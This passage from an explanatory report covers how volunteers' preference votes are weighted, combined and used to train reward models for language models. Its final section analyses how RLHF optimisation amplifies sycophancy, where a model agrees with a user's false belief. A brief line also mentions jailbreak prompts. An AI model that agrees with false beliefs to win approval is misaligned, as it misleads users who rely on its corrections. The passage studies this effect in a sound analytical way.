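After reweighting, thirty women account for a third of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 217. Weighting on education and region as well would reduce it further.

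Multilevel regression with post-stratification handles small cells better. It has three steps:

1. A statistical model predicts people's choices from their characteristics. It moves the estimates for small groups towards those for similar people, much as shrinkage moves a new volunteer's estimated accuracy towards the average.
2. The model predicts the choice of people in every cell, including cells with no volunteers.
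3. The developer averages the predictions, counting each cell according to its size in the target population.

For example, if one of four older women without a degree picks the long answer, the raw estimate for that cell is 25 per cent. If similar people pick it half the time and the model counts their choices as 12 votes, the estimate becomes (1 + 6)/(4 + 12) = 7/16, or about 44 per cent.

This method still needs the size of every cell. It also needs characteristics that are strongly related to the choice (*Making Online Polls More Accurate*, 2025).

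Reweighting can correct a very unbalanced sample under good conditions. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) applies it to polls that Xbox users chose to answer before the 2012 American presidential election. The researchers took the cell sizes from the previous election's exit polls, and their adjusted estimates were close to those of ordinary telephone polls. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which one of the Xbox researchers co-wrote, cautions that opt-in polling lacks a theoretical foundation. Its margins of error have no clear statistical meaning because nobody knows each person's chance of taking part.

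Petrova and colleagues adapted the method to comparisons between language models, using paid participants. They gave each language model an overall score and adjusted it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted the results to match American and British census data. The adjustments add together, so this approach would miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

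The method estimates how a population would vote on particular items and doesn't assign a weight to each label. It therefore suits rankings and pairs from a shared pool better than training data in which volunteers write their own prompts. Post-stratification or raking is simpler for that kind of training data.

### Weighting people or labels

Demographic weights are calculated for each person, but a reward model is trained on individual labels. If a developer attaches a woman's weight of 4.55 to each of her 200 labels, she has more influence than 1,600 men who gave one label each. Dividing each person's weight by the number of labels they gave prevents this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) calls this principle "one person, one voice".

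However, someone who clicked once now has as much influence as someone who judged 200 pairs, and a single click is a noisy record of what a person likes. A cap is a compromise. With a cap of $c$ labels, each label from person $i$ has the weight

$$\omega_i = w_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{c}{N_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is her demographic weight and $N_i$ is her number of labels. The next table shows the total influence of three people whose demographic weight is 1.

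| Labels cast | Weighting by label | Cap of 20 labels | Weighting by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 20 | 1 |

Randomly selecting 20 labels from each enthusiast, as described earlier, has the same effect on their influence as weighting. But weighting keeps all 200 labels, so the developer has a more precise record of each enthusiast's tastes without giving them more influence.

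A project can also test whether heavy contributors change the results before choosing a cap. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each visitor's first complete session. The preferences had the same direction and similar strength, so frequent visitors weren't responsible for the main results.

Weighting a person also weights the subjects she asks about. If the 110 women ask more about health than the men do, increasing their weight gives health more influence on the reward model. This is useful if women in the target population also ask more about health, but it distorts the mix of subjects if only the volunteers do, so the developer should check that mix separately.

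### Differences that weights can't correct

Weighting assumes that the volunteers in a group resemble the group's other members. In the example, 45 per cent of the women who volunteered preferred the long answer. If only 35 per cent of all women do, and the men who volunteered are typical of all men, the true share in the target population is 47.5 per cent. The weighted share is still 52.5 per cent, so the reward model scores the long answer higher even though most of the population prefers the other one. Recruiting more women of the same kind won't correct this.

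Weighting can increase the bias. If 70 per cent of the women who volunteer prefer the long answer but only 45 per cent of all women do, the true share of people who prefer it is 52.5 per cent. The unweighted estimate is 61.1 per cent, and weighting raises it to 65.0 per cent because it gives more influence to the least typical volunteers.

The best-known failure of a large self-selected sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. According to the history site History Matters, the magazine received more than two million postcards and predicted that Alfred Landon would win the presidency with 57 per cent of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide.

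The magazine had also asked how people voted in 1932. A statistics textbook from Runestone Academy reports that about 51 per cent of the respondents said they had voted Republican, compared with 40 per cent of actual voters. Post-stratifying by past vote would have given those respondents a weight of 0.78. This weighting would have predicted the right winner, but the estimates would still have been badly biased.

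Weighting has also failed to correct more recent surveys. In 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook invited a random sample of its users, but each person decided whether to answer. By May, the weighted results overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). Developers have no reason to expect better results from weighting the volunteers on an AI voting site, who don't even start as a random sample of invited people.

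Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested different adjustments on 24 questions with reliable benchmarks for the whole population. Even the best removed only about 30 per cent of the original bias. With weights based on demographics and politics, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 points, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points. A developer usually has no such benchmark for preferences between AI answers, so can't tell how much bias is left.

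### What weighting changed in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine resembles AI voting sites more closely, because its visitors were unpaid and chose between two outcomes when there was no correct answer. About 2.3 million people made about 40 million choices, and 492,921 of those people filled in an optional survey. About 70 per cent of participants were men.

Awad and colleagues post-stratified the Americans who had answered the survey, using age, sex, income and education. These volunteers filled 280 of the 300 cells, and the researchers dropped the other 20, which contained less than 4 per cent of the population. Of the nine preferences they studied, only the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

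The weights had little effect because the recorded characteristics were only weakly related to people's choices. Worldwide, men were about six percentage points less likely than women to spare female characters, after allowing for other characteristics. Reducing men from 70 to 50 per cent of the sample would therefore raise the overall rate of sparing female characters by only about 1.2 points.

This result doesn't show that the volunteers were representative. People who enjoy moral puzzles about cars might differ from others of the same age, sex, income and education, and weighting on those traits couldn't reveal the difference. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on society's preferences. Weighting by age would probably matter more for chatbot answers, since age clearly affected the model rankings in the study by Petrova and colleagues.

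### Drawing a representative panel by lottery

Instead of weighting everyone, a developer can train only on a representative panel of raters. Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas for age, sex and other characteristics. Sana and colleagues applied this method in February 2026 to PRISM, whose raters were paid:

1. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, sex and age, based on the American adult population. Each category could differ from its target by a tenth of the target.
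2. Software built a lottery over panels that met the quotas, giving the person with the lowest chance of selection the highest chance possible.
3. One draw produced a panel of 145 people, the largest size that could satisfy the quotas.

The researchers also tested a "soft panel", which keeps every rater and weights each one by their chance of being drawn. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation. Every copy trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller datasets made more passes through their data. The last column gives the approximate number of passes.

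| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| PRISM's own representative American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

To compare the models, the team used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. The lottery-panel model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8 per cent of the time and the model trained on PRISM's American subset 57.6 per cent. The soft-panel model beat the all-raters model only 52.0 per cent of the time. The overall order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

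Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values. But they prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average objective over all possible lottery panels. If representation were the main cause, the soft panel should have gained much more than two points. The large gain may come from the particular people drawn or from repeated training on a small dataset. Both small datasets did better than both large ones, which supports the second explanation.

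The researchers partly addressed this by training the two small-data models for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others'. The order stayed the same, but the lottery panel's data still went through training about 12 times. A better test would draw several panels and compare them with random groups of 145 people chosen without quotas. The published margins of error cover variation between rankings but not the chance involved in drawing a single panel.

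Even the two-point gain may not come from demographics. The soft panel based each rater's total influence on their chance of selection, while the all-raters model counted every pair equally. The weights therefore corrected the demographic balance but also reduced the influence of people who supplied many pairs. The panel was also meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

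### Demographic groups as stand-ins for values

Critics can object that demographic groups are poor stand-ins for values. A woman who compares chatbots in her spare time may share more tastes with the men who do the same than with most other women. In PRISM, personal information did little to predict individual choices. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Large weights make this problem worse, for example when 30 women represent a third of the population.

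Reweighting can work when the volunteers in each group are typical of that group, because weights only need to correct average differences between groups, not predict individual choices. It doesn't help when volunteers are atypical of their group, such as a woman who compares chatbots for fun.

It is better to weight volunteers on characteristics more closely related to their preferences. Pew Research Center cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often reduced bias very little and sometimes increased it. In Pew's own tests, the choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political variables to basic demographics reduced the average bias by another 1.4 points.

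A voting site could ask volunteers how often they use AI, how much they trust it and whether they prefer brief or detailed explanations. A census doesn't cover these questions, but the developer could put them to a small random sample of the target population, then weight the volunteers to match the sample's answers as well as its demographics. This would cost money and wouldn't capture every relevant value, but it would correct for enthusiasm about AI, which is probably the most obvious difference between volunteers and everyone else.

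### Combining representation and reliability

Representation weights give more influence to scarce groups, while reliability weights give more to people who answer factual questions correctly. The two conflict when people from a scarce group score lower on the gold items. Suppose the gold items are about programming, and the men in the example get 80 per cent right while the women get 70 per cent. The accuracy formula gives the men an average weight of about 1.39 and the women 0.85. If the developer balances the sexes and then multiplies by these weights, the women's share of the total weight falls from 50 to 38 per cent.

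For purely factual questions, the developer should use only reliability weights, since the correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on what a representative public believes. For matters of taste, only representation weights make sense. The conflict remains for votes that mix accuracy and taste, where the following order works best:

1. Remove invalid labels with tests of conduct. Petrova and colleagues did this during collection, removing participants after three warnings for low effort. It affected less than 1.6 per cent of their sample.
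2. Cap each person's influence.
3. Apply reliability weights, estimated from factual items only.
4. Calculate the representation weights last, so that each group's total influence after the earlier steps matches its share of the target population.

In the example, women as a group then keep half of the influence, and more reliable women count for more than less reliable ones. If the developer limits extreme weights afterwards, the group totals will shift again and need another check.

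Each set of weights reduces precision. If the reliability weights within each sex have a standard deviation of half their mean, the effective sample size falls from 392 to about 313. The developer should calculate the effective sample size from the final weights, because separate figures for each step would make the data look more precise than they are.

Calculating representation weights last can also hide an unfair filter, because the weights restore a group's total influence only through the members who passed the filter. A project should therefore publish each group's final weight alongside its exclusion rate.

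## Combining the labels and training the reward model

After filtering and weighting the votes, a project has to turn them into training data. For matters of taste, it should keep every vote, or the share of votes each answer received, because a majority vote makes people look more united than they are. A single reward trained on everyone's votes measures how often a response wins, not how much people care about the result. Some methods replace that reward with several rewards or a range of scores, but the most detailed methods need more votes from each person than voting sites usually get.

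### OpenAssistant's merged rankings

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked several replies at once, and Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings into one before training. They used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many people ranked one above the other.
2. Sort the results from the most one-sided to the closest.
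3. Accept them in that order, skipping any result that would complete a loop with those already accepted.
4. Read the final ranking off the accepted results.

In Kilcher and colleagues' example, three volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Two choose the order A, B, C, and one chooses B, A, C. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one. The method accepts the two unanimous results first and then places A above B. These results don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

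If the three volunteers instead produce the loop described earlier, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, the method has to skip one result. All three are equally strong, so the final order depends on how the software breaks ties. With only three rankers, every loop among three replies is tied in this way.

The merged ranking also omits how close each result was. In the first example, A's narrow win over B looks the same as its unanimous win over C. A reward model trained on the separate votes would settle on a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between the scores of A and B. In the merged ranking, A always beats B, so training on it keeps widening the gap. When a prompt has just two replies, ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote.

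Reinforcement learning with OpenAssistant's reward models had mixed results. Compared with the version trained only on example answers, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 68.0 to 68.5 on a group of standard benchmarks but fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on a programming test. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that one cause was training the reward models on replies written by people instead of by the model itself. It is unknown whether the merge also contributed.

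### How a majority vote exaggerates

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer friendly answers to terse ones, and a project has three people judge each of many such pairs. The friendly answer wins the majority if all three choose it or exactly two do, which has a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

The friendly answer therefore wins 64.8 per cent of the time in the majority's choices, so a reward model trained on them fits a gap of 0.61 instead of 0.41. The next table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement, with the fitted gap in brackets.

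| True share preferring A | Majority of three picks A | Majority of eleven picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 64.8% (0.61) | 75.3% (1.12) |
| 75% (1.10) | 84.4% (1.69) | 96.6% (3.34) |
| 90% (2.20) | 97.2% (3.55) | 99.97% (8.13) |

Taking the majority vote of just three raters widens every gap by at least half. Collecting more votes on each pair, which normally improves data, makes the exaggeration worse. With 101 raters, the majority would pick the friendly answer about 98 per cent of the time, and the reward model would learn that almost nobody prefers terse answers.

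The same effect is useful on factual questions. Suppose each rater independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right dose of a medicine. The developer wants the reward model to prefer the right dose every time, not to learn a 60/40 split, and a majority vote of eleven raters comes closer to that than a single rater does.

### Keeping the votes separate

To preserve a split in opinion, a developer can train on each vote separately or use the vote share as the target. If a share $p$ of the votes went to A, the loss for the pair is

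$$L = -p\,\ln \sigma(r_A-r_B) - (1-p)\,\ln \sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest when the model predicts that A wins with probability $p$, so a 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.41 however many people voted. Researchers call such a target a soft label.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compared merged and separate labels in a simplified theoretical model. Separate labels made it easier to train a well-calibrated model, one whose predictions of 60 per cent come true about 60 per cent of the time. Methods that used every label also learned faster if they correctly described how people choose. Methods that used merged labels learned more slowly but were more robust.

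Separate votes and vote shares are equivalent only if every pair has the same number of votes. Suppose a site has a shared pool of 20 pairs with 50 votes each, and thousands of other pairs with one vote each. With separate votes, a single pass through the data shows the model each pool pair 50 times, which risks the overfitting that a single pass is meant to avoid. With vote shares, each pair appears once, but a share based on 50 votes counts for no more than a single vote on another pair. For pairs with only one vote, there is nothing to combine, and the model learns the split in opinion from many similar pairs.

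When each item has only a few votes, how the model receives them may matter. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many crowdworkers had labelled. Cycling through an item's votes, one on each pass, worked better than training on the vote share when there were few votes, and equally well with the full set. Under this method, a reward model trained for only one pass would use just one vote from each pair, so the finding doesn't carry over directly.

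Developers also have to decide what counts as a vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a conversion for MultiPref, which uses a five-point scale. "Clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as one vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. If four annotators answer "A is clearly better", "A is slightly better", "B is slightly better" and "tie", A gets 2.5 of the four votes, which gives a log-odds gap of 0.51. The conversion keeps the disagreement between annotators but discards how strongly each one felt.

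### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali and colleagues tested how these choices affect a trained model. They combined their paid participants' five-point toxicity ratings in five ways. They then trained and scored the same seven models as in their experiment on raters' backgrounds.

| Method | Rating used for each response | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rating, kept separate | −24.2 points |
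| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest category | −22.9 points |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −15.8 points |
| Random choice | One rater's rating | −14.6 points |
| Full consensus | The shared rating, only where all raters agreed | −3.9 points |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. It also produced a larger training set. An average of 3.1 raters judged each of the 1,761 responses, giving 5,475 ratings in total, while majority voting left one rating per response.

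Averaging also leaves one rating per response, yet it came within 1.3 points of keeping every rating, which suggests that the larger set explains little of the difference. Size could still have had some effect, because each training pair needs one response rated higher than the other, and the two methods may have produced different numbers of pairs.

Majority voting may have done barely better than choosing one rater at random because it discarded most of the ratings. Three people using a five-point scale often choose three different ratings, such as "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "agree". No rating is then the most common, so majority voting picks one at random, while the average uses all three and comes out at "disagree". With votes between two answers, three people always produce a majority, so the loss would probably be smaller. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a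 useful signal, but this explanation is simpler and fits the finding that averaging, which also removes disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating.

Dataset size probably matters a great deal only for full consensus. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the responses, so this method kept only about 260.

In a related test, Ali and colleagues collapsed the five-point scale before training. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points with the full scale, 22.5 with three categories and 19.8 with two. The two-category version also dropped neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may come partly from having less data. A voting site could easily add "slightly better" and "much better" buttons to record some of this detail.

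These experiments measure toxicity rather than how faithfully a model represents its raters. A direct test would compare a reward model's predicted vote shares with the actual vote shares on pairs held out of training.

### What a pooled reward measures

Even when a developer keeps every vote, each one counts the same, however much the choice matters to the person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

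Suppose leaving the grant out of an answer makes it one point better for 80 per cent of users and ten points worse for the other 20 per cent. The answer's average value falls by 1.2 points, but the version without the grant wins 80 per cent of the votes, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward puts responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average success against all the others:

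$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each response any score, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally.

Under the Borda count, a reply can lose even when a majority ranks it first. If 60 per cent of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then B wins.

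| Reply | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B 0.31 above A, which predicts that about 58 per cent of people prefer B, but 60 per cent actually prefer A. If C weren't in the data, the reward model would rank A above B. Scores fitted to a voting site's data therefore depend partly on which other models the site hosts and how often it pairs them.

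This also gives voters a reason to lie. If the larger group pretends to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the incentive to misreport is a general problem. Casual visitors are unlikely to vote this way, but an organised group could.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof covers both people who always choose the response they value more and people whose judgment varies. When judgment varies, a pooled reward partly reflects the strength of people's preferences, since people with strong preferences choose more consistently. If 80 per cent of people choose A with a probability of 0.6 and the rest choose B with a probability of 0.95, A gets only 49 per cent of the votes. But each person can contribute at most one full vote, so a preference's influence can't keep growing in proportion to how much it matters.

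### Richer models and loops in the votes

As noted earlier, a richer reward model can tell more responses apart but also reveals more loops in the votes. Dong and colleagues measure both effects. They compare a reward model's expected loss, $\mathcal{L}(r)$, with the loss of a model that knows every true vote share, $\mathcal{L}^*$, and split the difference into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{lost distinctions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{inconsistent votes}}$$

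Here $\bar p$ is the true vote share, $\tilde p$ is the average share among pairs with the same internal representation in the model, $\Delta r$ is the score gap, and $D$ measures how far one probability is from another. The first part is large when different responses have the same representation, and the second is large when no set of scores can match the average shares $\tilde p$.

In Dong and colleagues' version of the loop of two-to-one results, a crude representation can't distinguish A from C. B beats one of them and loses to the other, so the average share is 50 per cent for every pair. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the whole excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison, comes from the lost distinction. A richer representation separates all three replies and removes this source of loss, but the best scores are still equal, so the same 0.057 now comes from inconsistent votes.

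Under a mild assumption, Dong and colleagues prove that the first part never grows as the representation becomes richer, while a lower bound on the second never falls. A similar result holds for direct preference optimisation. In their tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

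The rise at larger sizes in that last finding probably comes from how the scores were fitted or restricted, so it isn't a reason to use a smaller reward model. A model with a richer representation can still give two responses the same score wherever a cruder model would, so its best possible loss can't be higher than the cruder model's. The tests also gave a score to each group of similar items instead of training a full language model. A developer should choose the size by checking predictions on held-out votes, and shouldn't expect any size to remove the loops.

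### Putting weights in the loss

The smallest change to ordinary training is to multiply each rater's loss by a weight:

$$L = \sum_j w_j L_j$$

Here $L_j$ is the total loss on rater $j$'s labels, and $w_j$ can combine the caps, reliability weights and representation weights described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues propose basing the weight on the four kinds of consistency already discussed. Someone who scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.3 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.75 if the developer averages the scores, or 0.3 if the developer uses the lowest. Weighting still produces a single reward that measures win rates, but with the votes weighted.

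Weights of this kind require a lasting identifier for each rater and several gold items or repeated pairs. Representation weights require only the rater's answers to demographic questions, though capping heavy voters still requires an identifier.

Weighting a pair has a different effect from training on its vote share. Huang and colleagues' method gives a 3–1 split a weight of 0.59 but still trains on a single winner. The lower weight makes the score gap grow more slowly but doesn't set a point where it should stop. Training on the vote share of 75 per cent would stop it at 1.10.

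*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) needs no identifiers, because it estimates a weight $w_i$ for each comparison instead of each person. If the model gives the reported choice a probability $p_i$ of being the true preference, the chance of observing that label is

$$w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

A weight of 1 means the label is reliable, 0 means it is reversed, and 0.5 means it carries no information. With one weight per label, the data alone can't determine the weights. The method therefore assumes that most labels are reliable and uses a penalty so that only the minority that don't fit get lower weights.

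Reversing labels that don't fit works for clicks on the wrong button but is risky for matters of taste. If 40 per cent of people honestly prefer terse answers, their labels are the ones that don't fit, and reversing them all would turn a 60/40 split into a unanimous vote. The penalty determines how far the method goes in that direction, so a developer should check which labels received low weights before trusting the result.

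The competence models described earlier work on a fixed list of items and reverse a rater's labels when the rater's competence value is negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends them to a reward model that keeps learning while the policy changes. The method can protect against sabotage, but it assumes that people who consistently disagree with the rest are wrong.

### A range of scores for each response

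Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response. For example, if the scores follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and the spreads together. A wide spread warns the developer that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what instructions she had, affects how people judge the response.

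Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, whose raters were paid. Some chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but an ordinary reward model gets no information about which instruction applied. The new method detected the conflict without that information. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

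This method needs no identifiers and works with one label per person, but a single pair reveals little about the spread. A 60/40 split fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Telling these cases apart requires comparisons with many other responses. The spread also doesn't show who disagrees, and penalising it would favour inoffensive answers, much as bridging does on Community Notes.

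### Personal rewards

If a site has identifiers, it can model each person's taste. A separate reward model for everyone would need far too many labels, so low-rank methods learn a few shared rewards and give each person their own mixture of them. Freedman writes person $n$'s reward as

$$R_n(y) = w_{n1}V_1(y) + w_{n2}V_2(y) + \dots + w_{nK}V_K(y)$$

where the $V$s are the shared rewards and the $w$s are the person's weights. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on everyone's labels and adjusts both at once. Suppose one shared reward measures warmth and another brevity, although in practice they seldom have such clear meanings. A kind but long reply scores 3 and 0 on them, and a curt one scores 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the kind reply 2.4 and the curt one 0.4. Someone with the opposite weights gives them 0.6 and 1.6.

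Once the shared rewards exist, adding a person requires estimating only $K$ numbers. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. Most visitors to a site like Arena never supply that many, so the method would mainly represent enthusiasts. Even with ten comparisons, the benefit may be small, because in the follow-up to PRISM, training on people's own preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's.

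A developer who wants a single answer for everyone still has to combine the personal rewards. In Freedman's design, a jury of these rewards ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. The Borda count would choose B from the three replies in the Borda example. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular first choice, would choose A, because 60 per cent of the jury ranks it first. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change the result, and language models often write several similar answers. Freedman's tests used simulated annotators, so it is unclear how well the jury would represent real people.

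Choosing the rule openly has an advantage over using a pooled reward, which applies something close to the Borda count without anyone having decided on it. But this approach takes more computing, since the system has to write and score several answers to each prompt.

### Group rewards and the worst-off group

A developer can also train one reward for each group and choose the response that does best for whichever group likes it least:

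$$\max_y \; \min_g \; R_g(y)$$

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, follows this worst-off rule. It prevents a large group from outvoting a small one on every contested question. The method needs either the rater's group recorded with each label or enough votes per person to infer the groups. When a person's group is known, one label from that person is enough, provided the group as a whole supplies many.

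The rule compares scores between groups, but only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores within a group are meaningful. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change the preferences they represent, yet that group would almost never count as the worst off. A developer can avoid this by replacing each score with the share of the group that prefers the response to a fixed reference answer.

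With only 20 votes from a group, a share has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the smallest group will often look worst off by chance. The rule also gives a tiny group with extreme tastes as much power as a large one, and in the earlier example of the flawed business plan it would lead to the noncommittal reply. It therefore suits contested subjects where the developer can defend the choice of groups, but makes little sense for questions of layout or length.

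### Choosing a method

| Kind of item | Data available | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Several votes per pair, no identifiers | Majority vote |
| Factual | Several votes per pair, identifiers, and gold items or many shared pairs per person | One inferred answer, with more weight for accurate raters |
| Matter of taste | One vote per pair | Each vote as a separate label |
| Matter of taste | Several votes per pair | Vote shares |
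| Matter of taste, unbalanced volunteers | Identifiers and demographic answers | Separate votes with capped representation weights |
| Mixed instructions or unknown causes of disagreement | One vote per person, no identifiers | A distribution of scores, used mainly as a warning |
| Contested between known groups | A group for each label and many labels per group | Group rewards with a decision rule chosen in advance |
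| Contested between individuals | Identifiers and about ten or more votes per person | Low-rank personal rewards and a jury |

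## How training enlarges a bias in the labels

A reward model can match raters' votes exactly and still produce a policy that is far more biased than the raters. If 60 per cent of votes favour one kind of answer, strong optimisation can make the policy give that kind almost every time. Keeping every vote does not prevent this, although it avoids the exaggeration that majority voting causes.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. The central equations also apply to length, formatting or anything else a developer can measure in an answer.

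### From a small reward gap to a strong habit

Developers usually train the policy to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the language model before this stage. In the ideal case, the trained policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The number $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty. $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results.

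Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The base model agrees half the time and corrects the user the other half. Raters favour agreement by 60 to 40, so the reward model scores agreeing responses 0.41 higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41\beta}$, or $1.5^\beta$.

| Optimisation strength | Odds of agreement | Share of responses that agree |
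|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the policy agrees as often as the raters chose agreement. Higher strengths exaggerate the raters' preference. Because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, doubling every reward gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the strengths mean little without the scale of the rewards.

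A developer can also leave the base model unchanged, sample several responses and return the one with the highest reward. With four samples, the user gets a correction only if all four are corrections, so the chance of an agreeing response is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94 per cent. This method uses only the order of the scores, so a 51/49 preference among raters would also give 94 per cent. The example is extreme because only agreement affects the reward. If other qualities, independent of agreement, also varied the scores with a standard deviation of 1, the figure would be about 60 per cent.

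### When a behaviour grows

Shapira and colleagues' main theorem gives the exact change in any behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $g$ measures the behaviour in a response, for example 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a policy's responses to the prompt. The behaviour grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that responses with more of the behaviour tend to have a larger weight $e^{\beta r}$.

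In the muscle example at strength 5, agreeing responses have a weight of 7.59 and corrections a weight of 1, so $Z$ is 4.30. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.59 − 1), or 1.65. Dividing by 4.30 gives 0.38, so agreement rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

$$\beta \, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

where $p$ is the base model's rate of agreement and $\Delta$ is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections. Agreement then grows if the mean gap $\Delta$ is positive. At a strength of 0.1, the example gives 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.41, or about one percentage point.

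Under strong optimisation, a few exceptional responses can matter more than the mean. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95 per cent of corrections score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 3. Agreeing responses have the higher mean reward, and at strength 1 their share rises from 50 to 58 per cent. At strength 2 their share falls to 26 per cent, because the rare high-scoring corrections get far more weight. The reverse can also happen. A developer who checks only the mean rewards may therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

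### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The mean gap depends on how people vote on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects her. Shapira and colleagues summarise those votes with the average log-odds

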